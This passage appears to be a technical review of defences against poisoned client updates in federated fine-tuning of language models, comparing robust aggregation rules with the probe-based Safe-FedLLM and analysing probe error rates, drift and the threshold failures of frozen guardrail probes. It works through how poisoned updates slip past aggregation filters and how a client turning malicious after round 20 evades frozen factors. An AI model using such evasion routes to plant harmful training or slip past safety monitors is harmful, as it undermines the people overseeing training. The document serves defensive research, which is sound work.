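| Median, trimmed mean | Honest clients are in the majority and have similar values for each weight |
| DnC | Honest clients are in the majority, and poison stands out along the direction of greatest variation |
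| FLAME | Honest clients are in the majority and their models point in similar directions |
| FoolsGold | Attackers resemble one another more than honest clients do |
| FLTrust | The server has clean data similar to the clients' data |
| FLDetector | Honest updates are predictable, and the same clients return often |
| Trained probe | The attack resembles the labelled examples |

FLDetector needs clients to return, which seriously restricts its use in large federations. Behfar and Mortier (2026) proved in *Model Multiplicity for Adversarial Detection in Small Language Model Training* that detectors which rely on each client's history fail with high probability when clients rarely take part, because the server collects too few observations of each one. With 1,000 clients and three per round, the average client takes part about once every 330 rounds. A probe can score a client the first time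 it takes part.

### Five updates

Robust aggregation and outlier filters can fail on an update that a probe would catch. Suppose each update consists of two numbers. The honest updates are (−8, 0), (−3, 0.2), (2, −0.1) and (7, 0.1), and the poisoned one is (1, 2). The honest updates differ widely in the first direction, as updates from clients with different data would, and hardly at all in the second. The attacker needs to move the model in the second direction and has chosen an ordinary value for the first.

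With $n = 5$ and $f = 1$, Krum scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its two nearest updates. The poisoned update is closest to (2, −0.1), at a squared distance of 5.41, and to (−3, 0.2), at 19.24, so its score is 24.65. The lowest score among the honest updates is 30.45, for (2, −0.1). Krum selects the update with the lowest score, so it keeps the poisoned update and discards all the honest ones.

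Multi-Krum does only slightly better. If it keeps four of the five updates, it drops (−8, 0), which is honest but has the highest score. DnC, applied to both numbers, also drops (−8, 0), because the updates vary most in the first direction and (−8, 0) lies furthest out in it. Both methods then average the poisoned update with the three remaining honest ones.

The median and trimmed mean resist the attack, since 2 is clearly an extreme value for the second number. But this depends on the poison lying along one of the axes. In a neural network, a change in behaviour normally involves many weights at once. To imitate this, we can describe the same five updates with axes rotated by 45°:

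$$u = \frac{x + y}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{y - x}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The poisoned update now has $u = 2.12$ and $v = 0.71$, and neither value is extreme. The medians are 1.34 for $u$ and 0.71 for $v$, which convert back to (0.45, 1.45) in the original axes. The table shows each method's result in the original axes. The trimmed mean drops the lowest and highest values.

| Method | Original axes | Rotated axes |
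|---|---|---|
| Mean of the honest updates | (−0.5, 0.05) | (−0.5, 0.05) |
| Plain mean of all five | (−0.2, 0.44) | (−0.2, 0.44) |
| Krum | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Multi-Krum or DnC, keeping four | (1.75, 0.55) | (1.75, 0.55) |
| Median | (1, 0.1) | (0.45, 1.45) |
| Trimmed mean | (0, 0.1) | (0, 0.70) |

With rotated axes, every robust method in the table lets through more of the poisoned direction than the plain mean does.

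FoolsGold would also fail here. If these updates are each client's whole history, (−8, 0) and (−3, 0.2) point almost the same way, as do (2, −0.1) and (7, 0.1), but no other update points the same way as the poisoned one. FoolsGold would therefore reduce all four honest clients' weights to zero and keep only the poisoned update. The example is a little unfair to FoolsGold, because honest updates have much more room to differ when they contain millions of numbers. But Fung and colleagues did find that FoolsGold performed worst against a lone attacker.

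FLTrust's result depends on the server's data. If the server's update were (1, 0), the first two honest clients would get no weight because their updates point the other way, and the attacker would get a trust score of 0.45.

A probe that has learned from labelled examples that poison lies in the second direction can easily identify the poisoned update. After division by length, the second number is 0.89 for that update and at most 0.07 for the honest ones. Dropping the poisoned update gives exactly the honest mean. The probe needs no majority or comparison with other clients, but it must have learned the direction beforehand. A method without labels would have to infer from the updates alone which directions normally vary little, and ten updates with millions of numbers each contain far too little information for that.

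Krum's failure here depends on how many neighbours its score counts. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) counts one more than Blanchard and colleagues do. With that extra neighbour, the poisoned update scores 64.26 and the honest update (2, −0.1) scores 55.54 (leaving out a constant factor), so Krum selects the honest update. However, this update is slightly further from the honest mean than the poisoned one, and distance alone doesn't show which of the two would do more harm.

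#### When size gives the attack away

Now suppose the attacker sends (300, 0) instead. A probe that uses only direction gives the same output for this update as for an honest (7, 0). If the server relies on the probe and averages all five updates, the first number of the result is 59.6.

The other methods handle this update easily. Krum never selects it, because its nearest neighbour is 293 away. The median and trimmed mean both give 2 for the first number. Even a length limit like FLARE's works. Clipping updates to the median length, which is 7 here, makes the first number of the plain average 1.2.

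Nguyen and colleagues draw a similar distinction between backdoored models that deviate in direction, models that deviate in size, and stealthy ones that deviate little in either. FLAME's grouping by direction deals with the first group, and a length limit deals with the second. A probe's main advantage is with the stealthy group, if it has learned the small difference in direction that remains. Since a length limit needs no labels and takes almost no compute, there is little reason to run a direction-only probe without one.

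### The limit under non-IID data

Better design can't fully solve the problem of honest clients who differ. Bareilles and colleagues measure a rule's robustness by the smallest constant $\kappa$ for which

$$\lVert F - \bar{x}_S \rVert^2 \;\le\; \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{i \in S} \lVert x_i - \bar{x}_S \rVert^2$$

always holds. Here $F$ is the rule's output, $S$ is the set of $n - f$ honest clients, and $\bar{x}_S$ is the average of their updates. The left side is the squared error. The right side is $\kappa$ times the honest spread, meaning the average squared distance of honest updates from their own mean. Bareilles and colleagues show that for every rule

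$$\kappa \ge \frac{f}{n - 2f}$$

and that no rule has a finite $\kappa$ unless $n > 2f$, which is the honest-majority assumption in exact form.

An example with ten clients and three attackers shows where the limit comes from. Suppose each update is a single number, and seven clients send 0 while three send 1. If the seven are the honest clients, they all agree, so a robust rule has to return 0. But the three that sent 1 may instead be honest clients with unusual data, such as Finnish text, and the attackers may be among those that sent 0. The honest updates are then three 1s and four 0s, with a mean of 3/7, or 0.43. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so it returns 0 again. Its squared error is 0.184 and the honest spread is 0.245, which gives a ratio of 0.75, exactly $f/(n-2f)$.

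If the clients' data are IID, honest updates differ only by chance, so this limit matters less as each client gets more data. In Yin and colleagues' analysis, which assumes IID data, the unavoidable error due to attackers shrinks with the square root of the number of examples per client, so four times as much data halves it. With non-IID data, honest updates also differ because the clients' data really are different, and more data doesn't shrink that part of the difference.

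Actual aggregation rules are further from the ideal. For ten clients, three of them attackers, Bareilles and colleagues bound $\kappa$ for Multi-Krum (keeping seven updates) between 3 and about 7.8, compared with the theoretical minimum of 0.75. They also gave the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, although practitioners had preferred it to Krum for years.

The original guarantee for Krum has stricter conditions. With $n$ clients, $f$ of them attackers, it requires $n > 2f + 2$, honest updates drawn from a single distribution, and little noise. For ten clients, three of them attackers, Blanchard and colleagues' formula requires the typical distance between an honest update and the true gradient to be less than about 11% of the gradient's length. Clients that train on different kinds of conversation are unlikely to produce updates that close.

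Methods that treat each weight separately can also be much less accurate than the best possible estimator in large models. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) puts the worst-case error of two such methods, the median and trimmed mean, at $\sqrt{d}$ times the best achievable, where $d$ is the number of weights. This assumes that all that is known about honest updates is a limit on how much they vary in any one direction. For an adapter with 3.41 million weights, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 1,850. Typical updates won't be that unfavourable, but an attacker can aim for the worst case.

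Experiments also show the difference between IID and non-IID data. In a test with handwritten digits, Kavuri and colleagues gave 20 clients IID data and had 48% of them flip the labels of one class. Their defence, which combines an outlier filter with tests on server data, reached 92.50% accuracy, compared with 84.42% for plain averaging. Fung and colleagues also used handwritten digits, but gave each of their ten honest clients only one digit. Multi-Krum did especially badly, even though they configured it with the true number of attackers. It removed honest clients because their updates were far apart, while the attackers' updates were close together.

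The mathematical limit applies to every rule for combining updates, including one that weights them by a probe's scores. If an attacker finds a direction that the probe scores as honest, the scores do not limit how far a large enough update in that direction can move the average, so $\kappa$ is infinite. Weighting by a probe's scores protects better against attacks the probe can detect, but it gives no protection against the worst case.

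That may be a good exchange, because a robustness guarantee only limits how far the result can be from the honest average. The remaining error could still contain a backdoor or teach the model to answer dangerous requests. Krum does well by this measure even when it selects the poisoned update in the five-update example. The squared error is 6.05 and the honest spread is 31.26, a ratio of 0.19, while no rule can guarantee a ratio below 0.33 with one attacker among five.

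### Safe-FedLLM against seven other methods

Tao and colleagues compared Safe-FedLLM with Multi-Krum, trimmed mean, FoolsGold, DnC, FLAME, Residual and LASA. Residual re-weights clients by how far their values fall from a fitted trend, and LASA removes small entries from each update before filtering it layer by layer. Three of the ten clients were malicious and trained on harmful answers from BeaverTails. The table gives the rule-based safety score, where higher is safer. The first row is for federations with no malicious clients.

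| Method | Llama3.1-8B, LMSYS-Chat | Llama3.1-8B, WildChat | Qwen2.5-7B, LMSYS-Chat | Qwen2.5-7B, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90.77 | 84.81 | 97.69 | 97.31 |
| Plain averaging | 51.73 | 49.42 | 60.77 | 61.35 |
| Multi-Krum | 60.19 | 45.96 | 72.88 | 72.88 |
| Trimmed mean | 51.54 | 47.51 | 60.38 | 65.77 |
| FoolsGold | 53.27 | 51.54 | 72.12 | 72.88 |
| Residual | 53.08 | 50.58 | 60.77 | 63.65 |
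| DnC | 60.00 | 48.65 | 80.58 | 76.54 |
| FLAME | 52.50 | 43.46 | 77.88 | 75.00 |
| LASA | 61.73 | 45.58 | 67.50 | 68.46 |
| Step-Level | 88.85 | 80.58 | 70.38 | 83.65 |
| Client-Level | 84.42 | 82.12 | 69.04 | 83.85 |
| Shadow-Level | 91.92 | 79.42 | 97.88 | 97.50 |

On Llama3.1-8B, the probe-based methods score much higher than the others. With LMSYS-Chat, Shadow-Level scores 91.92, about the same as a federation that was never attacked, while the best of the other methods scores 61.73. With WildChat, five of the seven other methods did worse than plain averaging. Tao and colleagues don't explain this. The malicious clients all trained on the same kind of data, so their updates may have been more similar to each other than the honest clients' updates were, as in Fung and colleagues' experiment. A filter that favours similar updates would then favour the poisoned ones.

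The results for Qwen2.5-7B are more mixed. When the harmful answers came from LMSYS-Chat, DnC, FLAME, Multi-Krum and FoolsGold all beat Step-Level and Client-Level, and only Shadow-Level restored the model's original safety. Step-Level and Client-Level score updates to the shared adapter, while Shadow-Level scores updates to a separate adapter, so the problem is probably in how the probe scores the shared adapter's updates on this model and dataset. When the harmful answers came from MaliciousGen, all three variants beat every other method on both models, and Shadow-Level scored at least 97.31 on Qwen2.5-7B.

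DnC raised Qwen2.5-7B's safety by 15 to 20 points over plain averaging in all four combinations of datasets, which counts against Tao and colleagues' conclusion that traditional statistical defences fail when clients train only small adapters. Because DnC uses no labelled examples, the result also counts against Ye and colleagues' view that a server can hardly distinguish harmful-answer training from honest training using the updates alone.

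Some methods made the model less useful. On Qwen2.5-7B with LMSYS-Chat, the MT-Bench score was 5.15 with plain averaging and 5.17 with Shadow-Level, but 4.58 with DnC and 4.45 with FLAME. FLAME adds noise, which may partly explain its lower score. Safe-FedLLM also had one bad result, on Llama3.1-8B with WildChat, where Step-Level scored 3.02 and plain averaging scored 3.95. Each setting was run only once, so it is hard to know which of these differences would appear again.

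#### From 20% to 50% malicious clients

Tao and colleagues tested their own method with four different proportions of malicious clients, but tested the other methods only at 30%. The table gives rule-based safety on Llama3.1-8B with BeaverTails and LMSYS-Chat.

| Malicious clients | Plain averaging | Step-Level | Client-Level | Shadow-Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60.77 | 89.04 | 90.38 | 92.31 |
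| 30% | 51.73 | 88.85 | 84.42 | 91.92 |
| 40% | 43.27 | 90.96 | 83.65 | 91.73 |
| 50% | 45.77 | 88.85 | 91.35 | 94.04 |

The number of attackers has almost no effect on Shadow-Level. We should expect this from an accurate probe, because it classifies each update separately and doesn't depend on honest clients outnumbering malicious ones.

The results with WildChat are less reassuring under the stricter MD-Judge score. Llama3.1-8B scores 53.85 without an attack. When 50% of clients are malicious and use BeaverTails data, it scores 35.00 under Step-Level, 36.92 under Client-Level and 41.54 under Shadow-Level, compared with 5.00 under plain averaging. None of the three defenses fully restores the model's safety. Poison that gets past them may not be the only reason, since the model also has only five honest clients left to learn from.

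### Was the comparison fair?

The comparison was unequal, most obviously because the probe was trained on labelled poison from the same sources as the attack, while the seven other methods were given no examples of any kind. This advantage would be fair if the server could predict the attack and simulate it. Otherwise, the results are little help in choosing a method, because the probe hasn't been tested on unfamiliar attacks.

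Tao and colleagues mention FLTrust as earlier work but didn't include it or FLDetector in their experiments. Like the probe, FLTrust uses extra data on the server, but only clean data, so comparing the two would have helped show how much of the probe's advantage comes from labelled poison.

Drawing only three clients per round also put the other methods at a disadvantage. If three of the ten clients are malicious, they form the majority in 22 of the 120 possible draws, or 18% of rounds, and no method that relies on an honest majority can be expected to work in those rounds. The share of such rounds would be 33% if 40% of clients were malicious, and 50% if half were.

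Krum's original guarantee requires $n > 2f + 2$ for $n$ clients and $f$ attackers, so a round of three clients is too small to cover even one attacker. With $n = 3$ and $f = 1$, Krum also scores each update using $n - f - 2 = 0$ neighbours, so every update scores zero. Any working implementation must have used a different neighbour count or a different $f$, but Tao and colleagues don't list their settings for the other methods. The newer guarantee of Bareilles and colleagues needs only $n > 2f$, so it covers one attacker among three clients, but it allows Multi-Krum a squared error of up to about 9.7 times the spread of the honest updates. Trimmed mean has a similar problem because, with three values, it can either remove nothing or keep only the median.

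Suppose a majority-based method removes all poisoned updates when most of a round's three clients are honest, and otherwise lets through only poisoned ones. By a rough calculation, about 18% of the updates it used would be poisoned. That is close to the 20% in an undefended federation with two malicious clients among ten, which scored 60.77 on Llama3.1-8B and 77.69 on Qwen2.5-7B with LMSYS-Chat. The best scores among the seven other methods were 61.73 and 80.58, so on these data the best of them did about as well as a majority-based method could be expected to do with three clients per round.

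The simplest fix would be to include all ten clients in every round. With three attackers, $n = 10$ is greater than $2f + 2 = 8$, so Krum would meet that condition of its guarantee, though not necessarily those on noise and identical distributions. The probe might well still do better, given how badly the other methods did on Llama3.1-8B with WildChat, but the margin would be more meaningful. With four or five attackers, Krum would not meet the condition even with full participation. A probe has a real advantage in that case and in any federation that can draw only a few clients at a time.

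### Time and memory

A probe is cheap to run. Tao and colleagues measured the cost on Llama3.1-8B with 30% malicious clients:

| Method | Training time | Trainable parameters | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 2 h 35 min | 3.41 million | 20.62 GB |
| Step-Level | 2 h 40 min | 3.41 million | 20.62 GB |
| Client-Level | 2 h 40 min | 3.41 million | 20.62 GB |
| Shadow-Level | 2 h 40 min | 6.82 million | 41.24 GB |

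All three variants add five minutes, or 3.2%. The measurements apparently leave out the simulation that produces the probe's training examples. At the same speed, the simulation's ten rounds would take about 15 minutes for each base model.

Shadow-Level, the most effective variant, uses exactly twice as much memory as plain averaging, which suggests that each client loads a second copy of the whole model to train both adapters at once. The second adapter alone would add only about 14 MB, since it has 3.41 million parameters at 32-bit precision. Training the adapters one after the other on a single copy should avoid most of the extra memory but would roughly double the training time. In a real federation, this training would run on the clients' own hardware, and a client with a 24 GB graphics card could run Step-Level or Client-Level but not Shadow-Level as tested.

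Tao and colleagues don't report how much computation the other methods need. Krum compares every pair of updates. That takes only 45 comparisons per round with ten clients, but about 500,000 with 1,000 clients. A probe's computation grows only in proportion to the number of clients.

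## How often is a probe wrong, and do its error rates last?

On Llama3.1-8B, the probe in Safe-FedLLM catches nearly every poisoned update. Two of its three variants also flag roughly one honest update in ten and become less accurate as training goes on. The harm from these errors depends on how common poisoning is, which honest clients the probe flags, and how long the server keeps using the same probe.

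### Error rates in Safe-FedLLM

Tao and colleagues compared the probe's classifications with what each client was actually doing. The table gives the results with BeaverTails and LMSYS-Chat. Precision is the share of flags that are correct. Client-Level classifies each client's final update in a round, while Step-Level and Shadow-Level classify each of the client's ten local steps.

| Variant | Malicious clients | TPR | FPR | Precision |
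|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-Level | 20% | 97.14% | 15.22% | 66.02% |
| Step-Level | 30% | 98.00% | 4.75% | 91.16% |
| Step-Level | 40% | 99.20% | 11.71% | 85.81% |
| Step-Level | 50% | 98.06% | 17.24% | 85.88% |
| Client-Level | 20% | 100% | 13.04% | 70.00% |
| Client-Level | 30% | 100% | 7.50% | 86.96% |
| Client-Level | 40% | 100% | 8.57% | 89.29% |
| Client-Level | 50% | 100% | 13.79% | 88.57% |
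| Shadow-Level | 20% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Shadow-Level | 30% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Shadow-Level | 40% | 100% | 0.57% | 99.21% |
| Shadow-Level | 50% | 99.35% | 0% | 100% |

Tao and colleagues publish percentages without counts, but we can infer them. With 30% malicious clients, the Client-Level figures fit 20 poisoned updates and 40 honest ones. On those counts, the probe flagged all 20 poisoned updates and 3 of the honest ones (7.5%), so 20 of its 23 flags were correct (86.96%). Three clients per round would send 60 updates in the first 20 rounds. The other Client-Level rows also fit 60 updates, and the Step-Level and Shadow-Level rows fit 600 local steps, ten per update. If this inference is right, none of these error rates covers the last 80 rounds of training.

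The same arithmetic works for the other three combinations of datasets. Adding up all 16 settings (four combinations, each with four shares of malicious clients) gives these approximate totals:

| Variant | Poisoned items missed | Honest items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Step-Level | 32 of 3,600 (0.9%) | 700 of 6,000 (12%) |
| Client-Level | 0 of 360 | 54 of 600 (9%) |
| Shadow-Level | 6 of 3,600 (0.2%) | 4 of 6,000 (0.07%) |

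Shadow-Level cuts a client's security factor by more than half for a single flagged step. This penalty rarely affects honest clients because there were only 4 false flags in 6,000 honest steps, but it would be a serious problem with Step-Level's error rate.

Tao and colleagues report detection rates only for Llama3.1-8B. The probe may have made many more mistakes on Qwen2.5-7B, where Step-Level and Client-Level restored much less of the model's safety with these two datasets. Detection rates for Qwen2.5-7B would have been more informative than another set of good results.

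### How much a small test can show

Catching 20 poisoned updates out of 20 only rules out miss rates above about 14%, at 95% confidence. If the probe misses a share $q$ of poisoned updates and each verdict is independent, its chance of catching 20 in a row is $(1-q)^{20}$, which is about 5% when $q$ is 14%.

The verdicts are not independent, because the 20 updates came from only three malicious clients, each with its own fixed dataset. If the probe always reached the same verdict on the same client, the test would amount to three trials and would only rule out miss rates above 63%. The real uncertainty lies somewhere between that figure and the one for 20 independent updates. Client-Level reports no misses in 360 poisoned updates across all the settings, which is more reassuring, but those settings all draw their harmful answers from the same two sources.

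The false positive rate is uncertain too. With 30% malicious clients, the probe wrongly flagged 3 of 40 honest updates (7.5%), which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 20%, even if the verdicts are independent. With 50% malicious clients, it wrongly flagged 4 of 29 (13.8%). With so few updates, the difference between the two rates could easily be chance.

### When poison is rare

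The TPR and FPR don't tell an operator how likely a flagged update is to be poisoned. That also depends on the share $\pi$ of updates that are poisoned in the first place:

$$P(\text{poisoned} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{\text{TPR}\cdot\pi}{\text{TPR}\cdot\pi + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\pi)}$$

The table applies this to 1,000 updates, using Client-Level's TPR of 100% and FPR of 7.5%.

| Share of updates poisoned | Poisoned updates flagged | Honest updates flagged | Flags that are correct |
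|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 300 | 53 | 85% |
| 10% | 100 | 68 | 60% |
| 1% | 10 | 74 | 12% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 75 | 1.3% |

The first row is slightly below the 86.96% that Tao and colleagues report because it assumes 30% of updates are poisoned, while a third were poisoned in their test. When only 20% of clients were malicious, their results show that Client-Level still caught every poisoned update, but 30% of its flags were wrong.

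Poisoning can succeed even when it is far rarer than this. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word-prediction experiment, 8 compromised clients among 80,000 were enough to plant a backdoor. If clients took part equally often, one update in 10,000 would be poisoned, and a probe with an FPR of 7.5% would raise about 750 false alarms for each correct alarm.

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the server responds. If the server only reduces the weight of flagged updates for one round, it loses some of the benefit of 7.5% of honest updates, which is tolerable in a large federation. If it bans every flagged client, then in the 1% row it bans about seven honest clients for each malicious one.

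If 1% of updates are poisoned, the FPR would have to be about 0.11% or less for nine out of ten flags to be correct. To confirm a rate that low, an operator would need to test about 2,700 independent honest updates without a false flag. Shadow-Level raised 4 false flags in 6,000 honest steps, which suggests that it might be accurate enough, but those steps came from only 600 honest client updates, many of them from the same clients.

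### Which honest clients the probe flags

At an FPR of 7.5% per round, an honest client that took part in 20 rounds would have a 79% chance ($1 - 0.925^{20}$) of at least one false flag if errors were independent. A client typically takes part in about six rounds before the factors freeze, which would make the chance 37%.

Independent errors would also be easy to reduce. The server could wait to act until it had flagged a client in two consecutive rounds, which would happen to an honest client 0.56% of the time. If 1% of clients were malicious and all of them were flagged both times, malicious clients would make up 64% of those the server acted against, up from 12% with a single flag.

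Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because a client trains on much the same data every round. Suppose the probe flags one of seven honest clients in half of its rounds and never flags the other six. The average FPR is about 7.1%, close to the rate Tao and colleagues measured, but the flagged client is almost certain to be flagged again over many rounds. Waiting for two flags in a row doesn't protect this client, because it gets two in a row a quarter of the time.

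Client-Level would permanently reduce the weight of such a client's data, because of the freeze after round 20. Suppose the client scores 0.85 in half of its rounds and 0.5 in the rest, while the other honest clients score 0.3. Its security factor settles at about 0.47 and theirs at about 0.87, so its data count for a little over half as much as theirs.

Most of the evidence that errors fall mainly on unusual clients comes from outlier filters. Gangwal, Conti and Pauselli (2025) report that when clients hold different proportions of each class, existing defences often flag honest outliers and miss carefully made poisoned updates. *Coward* (2025), which proposes a backdoor detector, examined individual clients in a highly non-IID federation where some honest clients had large, very lopsided datasets. The honest updates varied in direction, and most were slightly larger than the malicious client's,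 so a filter that flags abnormally large updates would have flagged the wrong clients.

A trained probe can accept an update that is merely unusual, so it should make a different kind of mistake. Honest conversations at a crisis helpline or a security company cover topics that also appear in BeaverTails, so the probe would be more likely to wrongly flag their updates than those from the client with Finnish-speaking users.

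Safe-FedLLM provides little evidence about this risk. In each federation, all the honest clients drew their data from a single collection of chatbot conversations, so their data probably varied much less than data from a group of hospitals or companies would. Tao and colleagues also report a single FPR across all honest clients. Separate rates for each client would show whether the false flags were spread out or fell on one or two clients, and the server could measure these rates in its simulation before training starts.

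Besides missing a round, a falsely accused organisation can suffer damage to its reputation, be excluded from later projects and lose any payment for taking part, according to *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025). *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (2024) points out that unusual data often contain information that the other clients don't have, so the shared model can lose that information too.

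### Why the probe gets worse during training

Tao and colleagues report that the precision of Step-Level and Client-Level falls steadily over the rounds. They attribute this to drift. The learning rate decreases and the shared model changes, so later updates no longer look like the updates they trained the probe on, which came from the first ten simulated rounds.

The smaller learning rate can't be the whole explanation, because the probe divides every update by its length. The direction of the updates must change too. One likely reason is that the training signal weakens once the model has learned most of what it can from a client's data. Random variation between batches then makes up a larger share of the update, and dividing by a small length magnifies that variation along with the signal.

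The other reason is the dependence of $B$ on $A$. If $G$ is the direction in which the loss increases with the full weight matrix $W$, the gradient for $B$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B} = G A^\top$$

where $L$ is the loss. The same training data can therefore produce a different change in $B$ once $A$ has changed. For example, suppose $G = (-1, 0)$. If $A$ is the identity matrix, a small step of gradient descent moves $B$ in the direction $(1, 0)$. If later training has rotated $A$ to

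$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & -0.6 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

the step moves $B$ in the direction $(0.8, 0.6)$. A probe that learned to recognise poison by the first entry now gets a weaker signal, and the second entry may count as evidence of something else.

This would also explain why the probe works well at first. The gradient for $A$ is $B^\top G$, which is zero while $B$ is zero, so $A$ changes only after $B$ does. In the early rounds, $A$ is still close to the starting values that the clients share with the simulation. Later, it depends on the federation's particular history, which the simulation could not have predicted.

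Precision alone doesn't show which kind of error is increasing. If Client-Level's precision dropped from 87% to 70%, again with 20 poisoned and 40 honest updates, the FPR could have risen from 7.5% to about 21% while the probe still caught every poisoned update. That would be a nuisance for honest clients. Or the FPR could have stayed the same while the TPR fell to 35%, which would leave the shared model poorly defended because the probe would miss 13 of the 20 poisoned updates. To judge how serious the drift is, we would need both rates for each part of training.

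#### Freezing the factors

Step-Level and Client-Level deal with drift by no longer using the probe's output after round 20. This works if clients never change their behaviour, and Tao and colleagues' results suggest that the early classifications are good enough to protect Llama3.1-8B for the remaining 80 rounds. But the malicious clients in these experiments train on harmful answers from the start, so the experiments don't show what happens if a client turns malicious later.

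Suppose that all ten clients behave honestly for 20 rounds and get a factor of 0.87, and that three of them then switch to harmful answers. All ten still have equal weight, as in plain averaging, so the three provide 30% of the average for the rest of training. The rule that skips suspicious rounds doesn't help, because the mean factor stays at 0.87, above the limit of 0.2. An attacker needs to know when to start, but not how the probe works. The attacker could also be someone who breaks into an honest organisation's systems in round 50.

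#### Keeping a separate adapter for the probe

Shadow-Level is designed to remove the drift. The shadow adapter is unaffected by changes in the shared model and has a constant learning rate, so in principle a client's shadow updates in round 90 should look much like those in round 1. Tao and colleagues report that Shadow-Level's accuracy remains stable across rounds. Because Shadow-Level never freezes a client's factor, it can react when a client starts training on harmful data in round 21 or later.

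This may not remove drift completely. Tao and colleagues call the shadow branch "fixed" but don't specify whether the shadow adapter returns to its starting values each round. If it doesn't, it will gradually adapt to its own client's data, so its updates may drift. They write that the constant learning rate "helps reduce" drift, which suggests that some remains.

If the shadow adapter does restart each round, every round repeats nearly the same test on nearly the same data. This makes the results more consistent but also makes errors persist. An honest client that looks malicious in one round will probably look malicious in all of them, and Shadow-Level will reduce its factor every time. The very low FPR suggests this didn't happen in Tao and colleagues' experiments, but their honest clients were fairly similar to one another.

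#### Starting from the same adapter

The probe's error rates also depend on the clients starting from the same random adapter as the simulation. The probe could fail badly with a different starting adapter, because the meaning of $B$ depends on $A$, but Tao and colleagues report no error rates for that case.

In ordinary federated averaging, the server can meet this requirement by including the right adapter with the starting weights it sends out. The requirement becomes a problem if clients create their own adapters, or if the federation continues from an already trained adapter. In the second case, the server would have to rerun the simulation and train a new probe, as it would after a change of base model.

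A shared random seed fixes only the starting point, so $A$ can still change later. The shadow adapter avoids this problem only if it keeps returning to that starting point.

### What happens to frozen probes elsewhere

Researchers have studied drift in more detail for a different kind of probe, which flags harmful prompts by reading a model's activations (the internal numbers it computes while processing a prompt). These probes monitor models in use, not updates from clients, but a similar problem arises when the developer updates the model and leaves the probe unchanged.

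Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found that storing a model's weights at lower precision usually did little harm to such probes, while fine-tuning with small adapters often made them less accurate. The information the probe needed was usually still there, but no longer in the direction the probe had learned. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) measured drops of roughly 8 to 10 points in AUC (on a scale of 0 to 100) when small fine-tunes based on BeaverTails taught Qwen2.5-3B to refuse harmful requests. A probe that instead uses an activation's similarity to the activations of fixed reference inputs lost less than 5 points on average.

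#### The ranking survives but the threshold fails

A probe can become unsafe to use even if its AUC stays stable. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained linear probes to distinguish harmful from benign prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts. They then replaced the model with its successor, kept the probe and threshold, and scored the same prompts again. They tested 16 updates between public models, two of them on two datasets, for a total of 18 comparisons. For each comparison, they trained five probes and split the benign prompts 1,000 times into one set for choosing the threshold and another for testing it.

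The AUC never changed by more than 0.0058, but the FPR at least doubled in 10 of the 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in another. The table shows four of the comparisons, including the largest change in each direction.

| Update | FPR multiplied by | TPR before and after | AUC before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
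| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruct | 1.6 | 37% → 43% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the first case, the FPR rose from 1.01% to 15.12% on average. (The 17.4 in the table is an average of ratios, so it differs from the ratio of these averages.) In the last case, the probe flagged fewer benign prompts but missed most of the harmful ones.

An update can raise a probe's false positive rate without changing its AUC. Suppose the scores of benign prompts are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If the update adds 1.3 to every score, harmful and benign alike, the ranking and the AUC stay the same. But the threshold is now only 1.03 standard deviations above the benign mean, so the probe flags about 15% of benign prompts.

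In practice, the spread of the scores changes as well as the mean. Shire and Kim tested whether changes in the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores could account for the new false positive rate. In 63 comparisons with preregistered predictions, using both changes predicted the rate to within a factor of 1.5 about 90% of the time. Using only the change in the mean did so 73% of the time.

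They also fine-tuned Mistral-7B v0.1 with LoRA adapters. Fine-tuning on a safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, changed the false positive rate far more than fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. The effect was largest after 25 steps, the shortest run they tried. This suggests that drift need not be gradual, but they used one model, one training run per setting and a learning rate four times that of Tao and colleagues.

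Eight of the nine comparisons in Shire and Kim's first group of updates failed, but only three of the nine in their second. The first group mostly covered updates that turned base models into instruction-following models, while the second mostly covered updates between instruction-following models. Shire and Kim chose only the second group's pairs by a rule fixed in advance. The groups also differed in how the models received the prompts, so the results can't show which difference mattered.

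#### Resetting the threshold

When only the scores have shifted, resetting the probe's threshold can correct its FPR without new labels or retraining. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored benign prompts through the updated model and set a new threshold that flagged 1% of them. In all nine comparisons in the first group, this brought the average FPR on other prompts back to between 0.98% and 1.02%. It did not always restore detection. After the update of Mistral-7B v0.1 in the table, the probe with its new threshold caught 35% of harmful prompts, compared with 40% before the update.

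A federated server could do something similar. Every few rounds, it could train some simulated honest clients from the current shared adapter, score their updates with the probe, and move the threshold if the probe flags too many. At the earlier estimate of 31 seconds per update, 100 simulated updates would take about 52 minutes, a third as long as Tao and colleagues' whole undefended run. A sample of 100 would be enough to notice a rise in the FPR from 5% to 20%, but not to set a threshold for an FPR of 0.1%.

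A new threshold would not be enough if drift changed the direction of poisoned updates, as the example with the rotated $A$ suggests it might. The server would have to simulate poisoned clients as well and train a new probe from the current adapter. This seems better than freezing the factors, because the server could keep checking clients after round 20. Tao and colleagues don't test retraining, so we don't know how often the server would need to do it or whether the probe would stay accurate in between.

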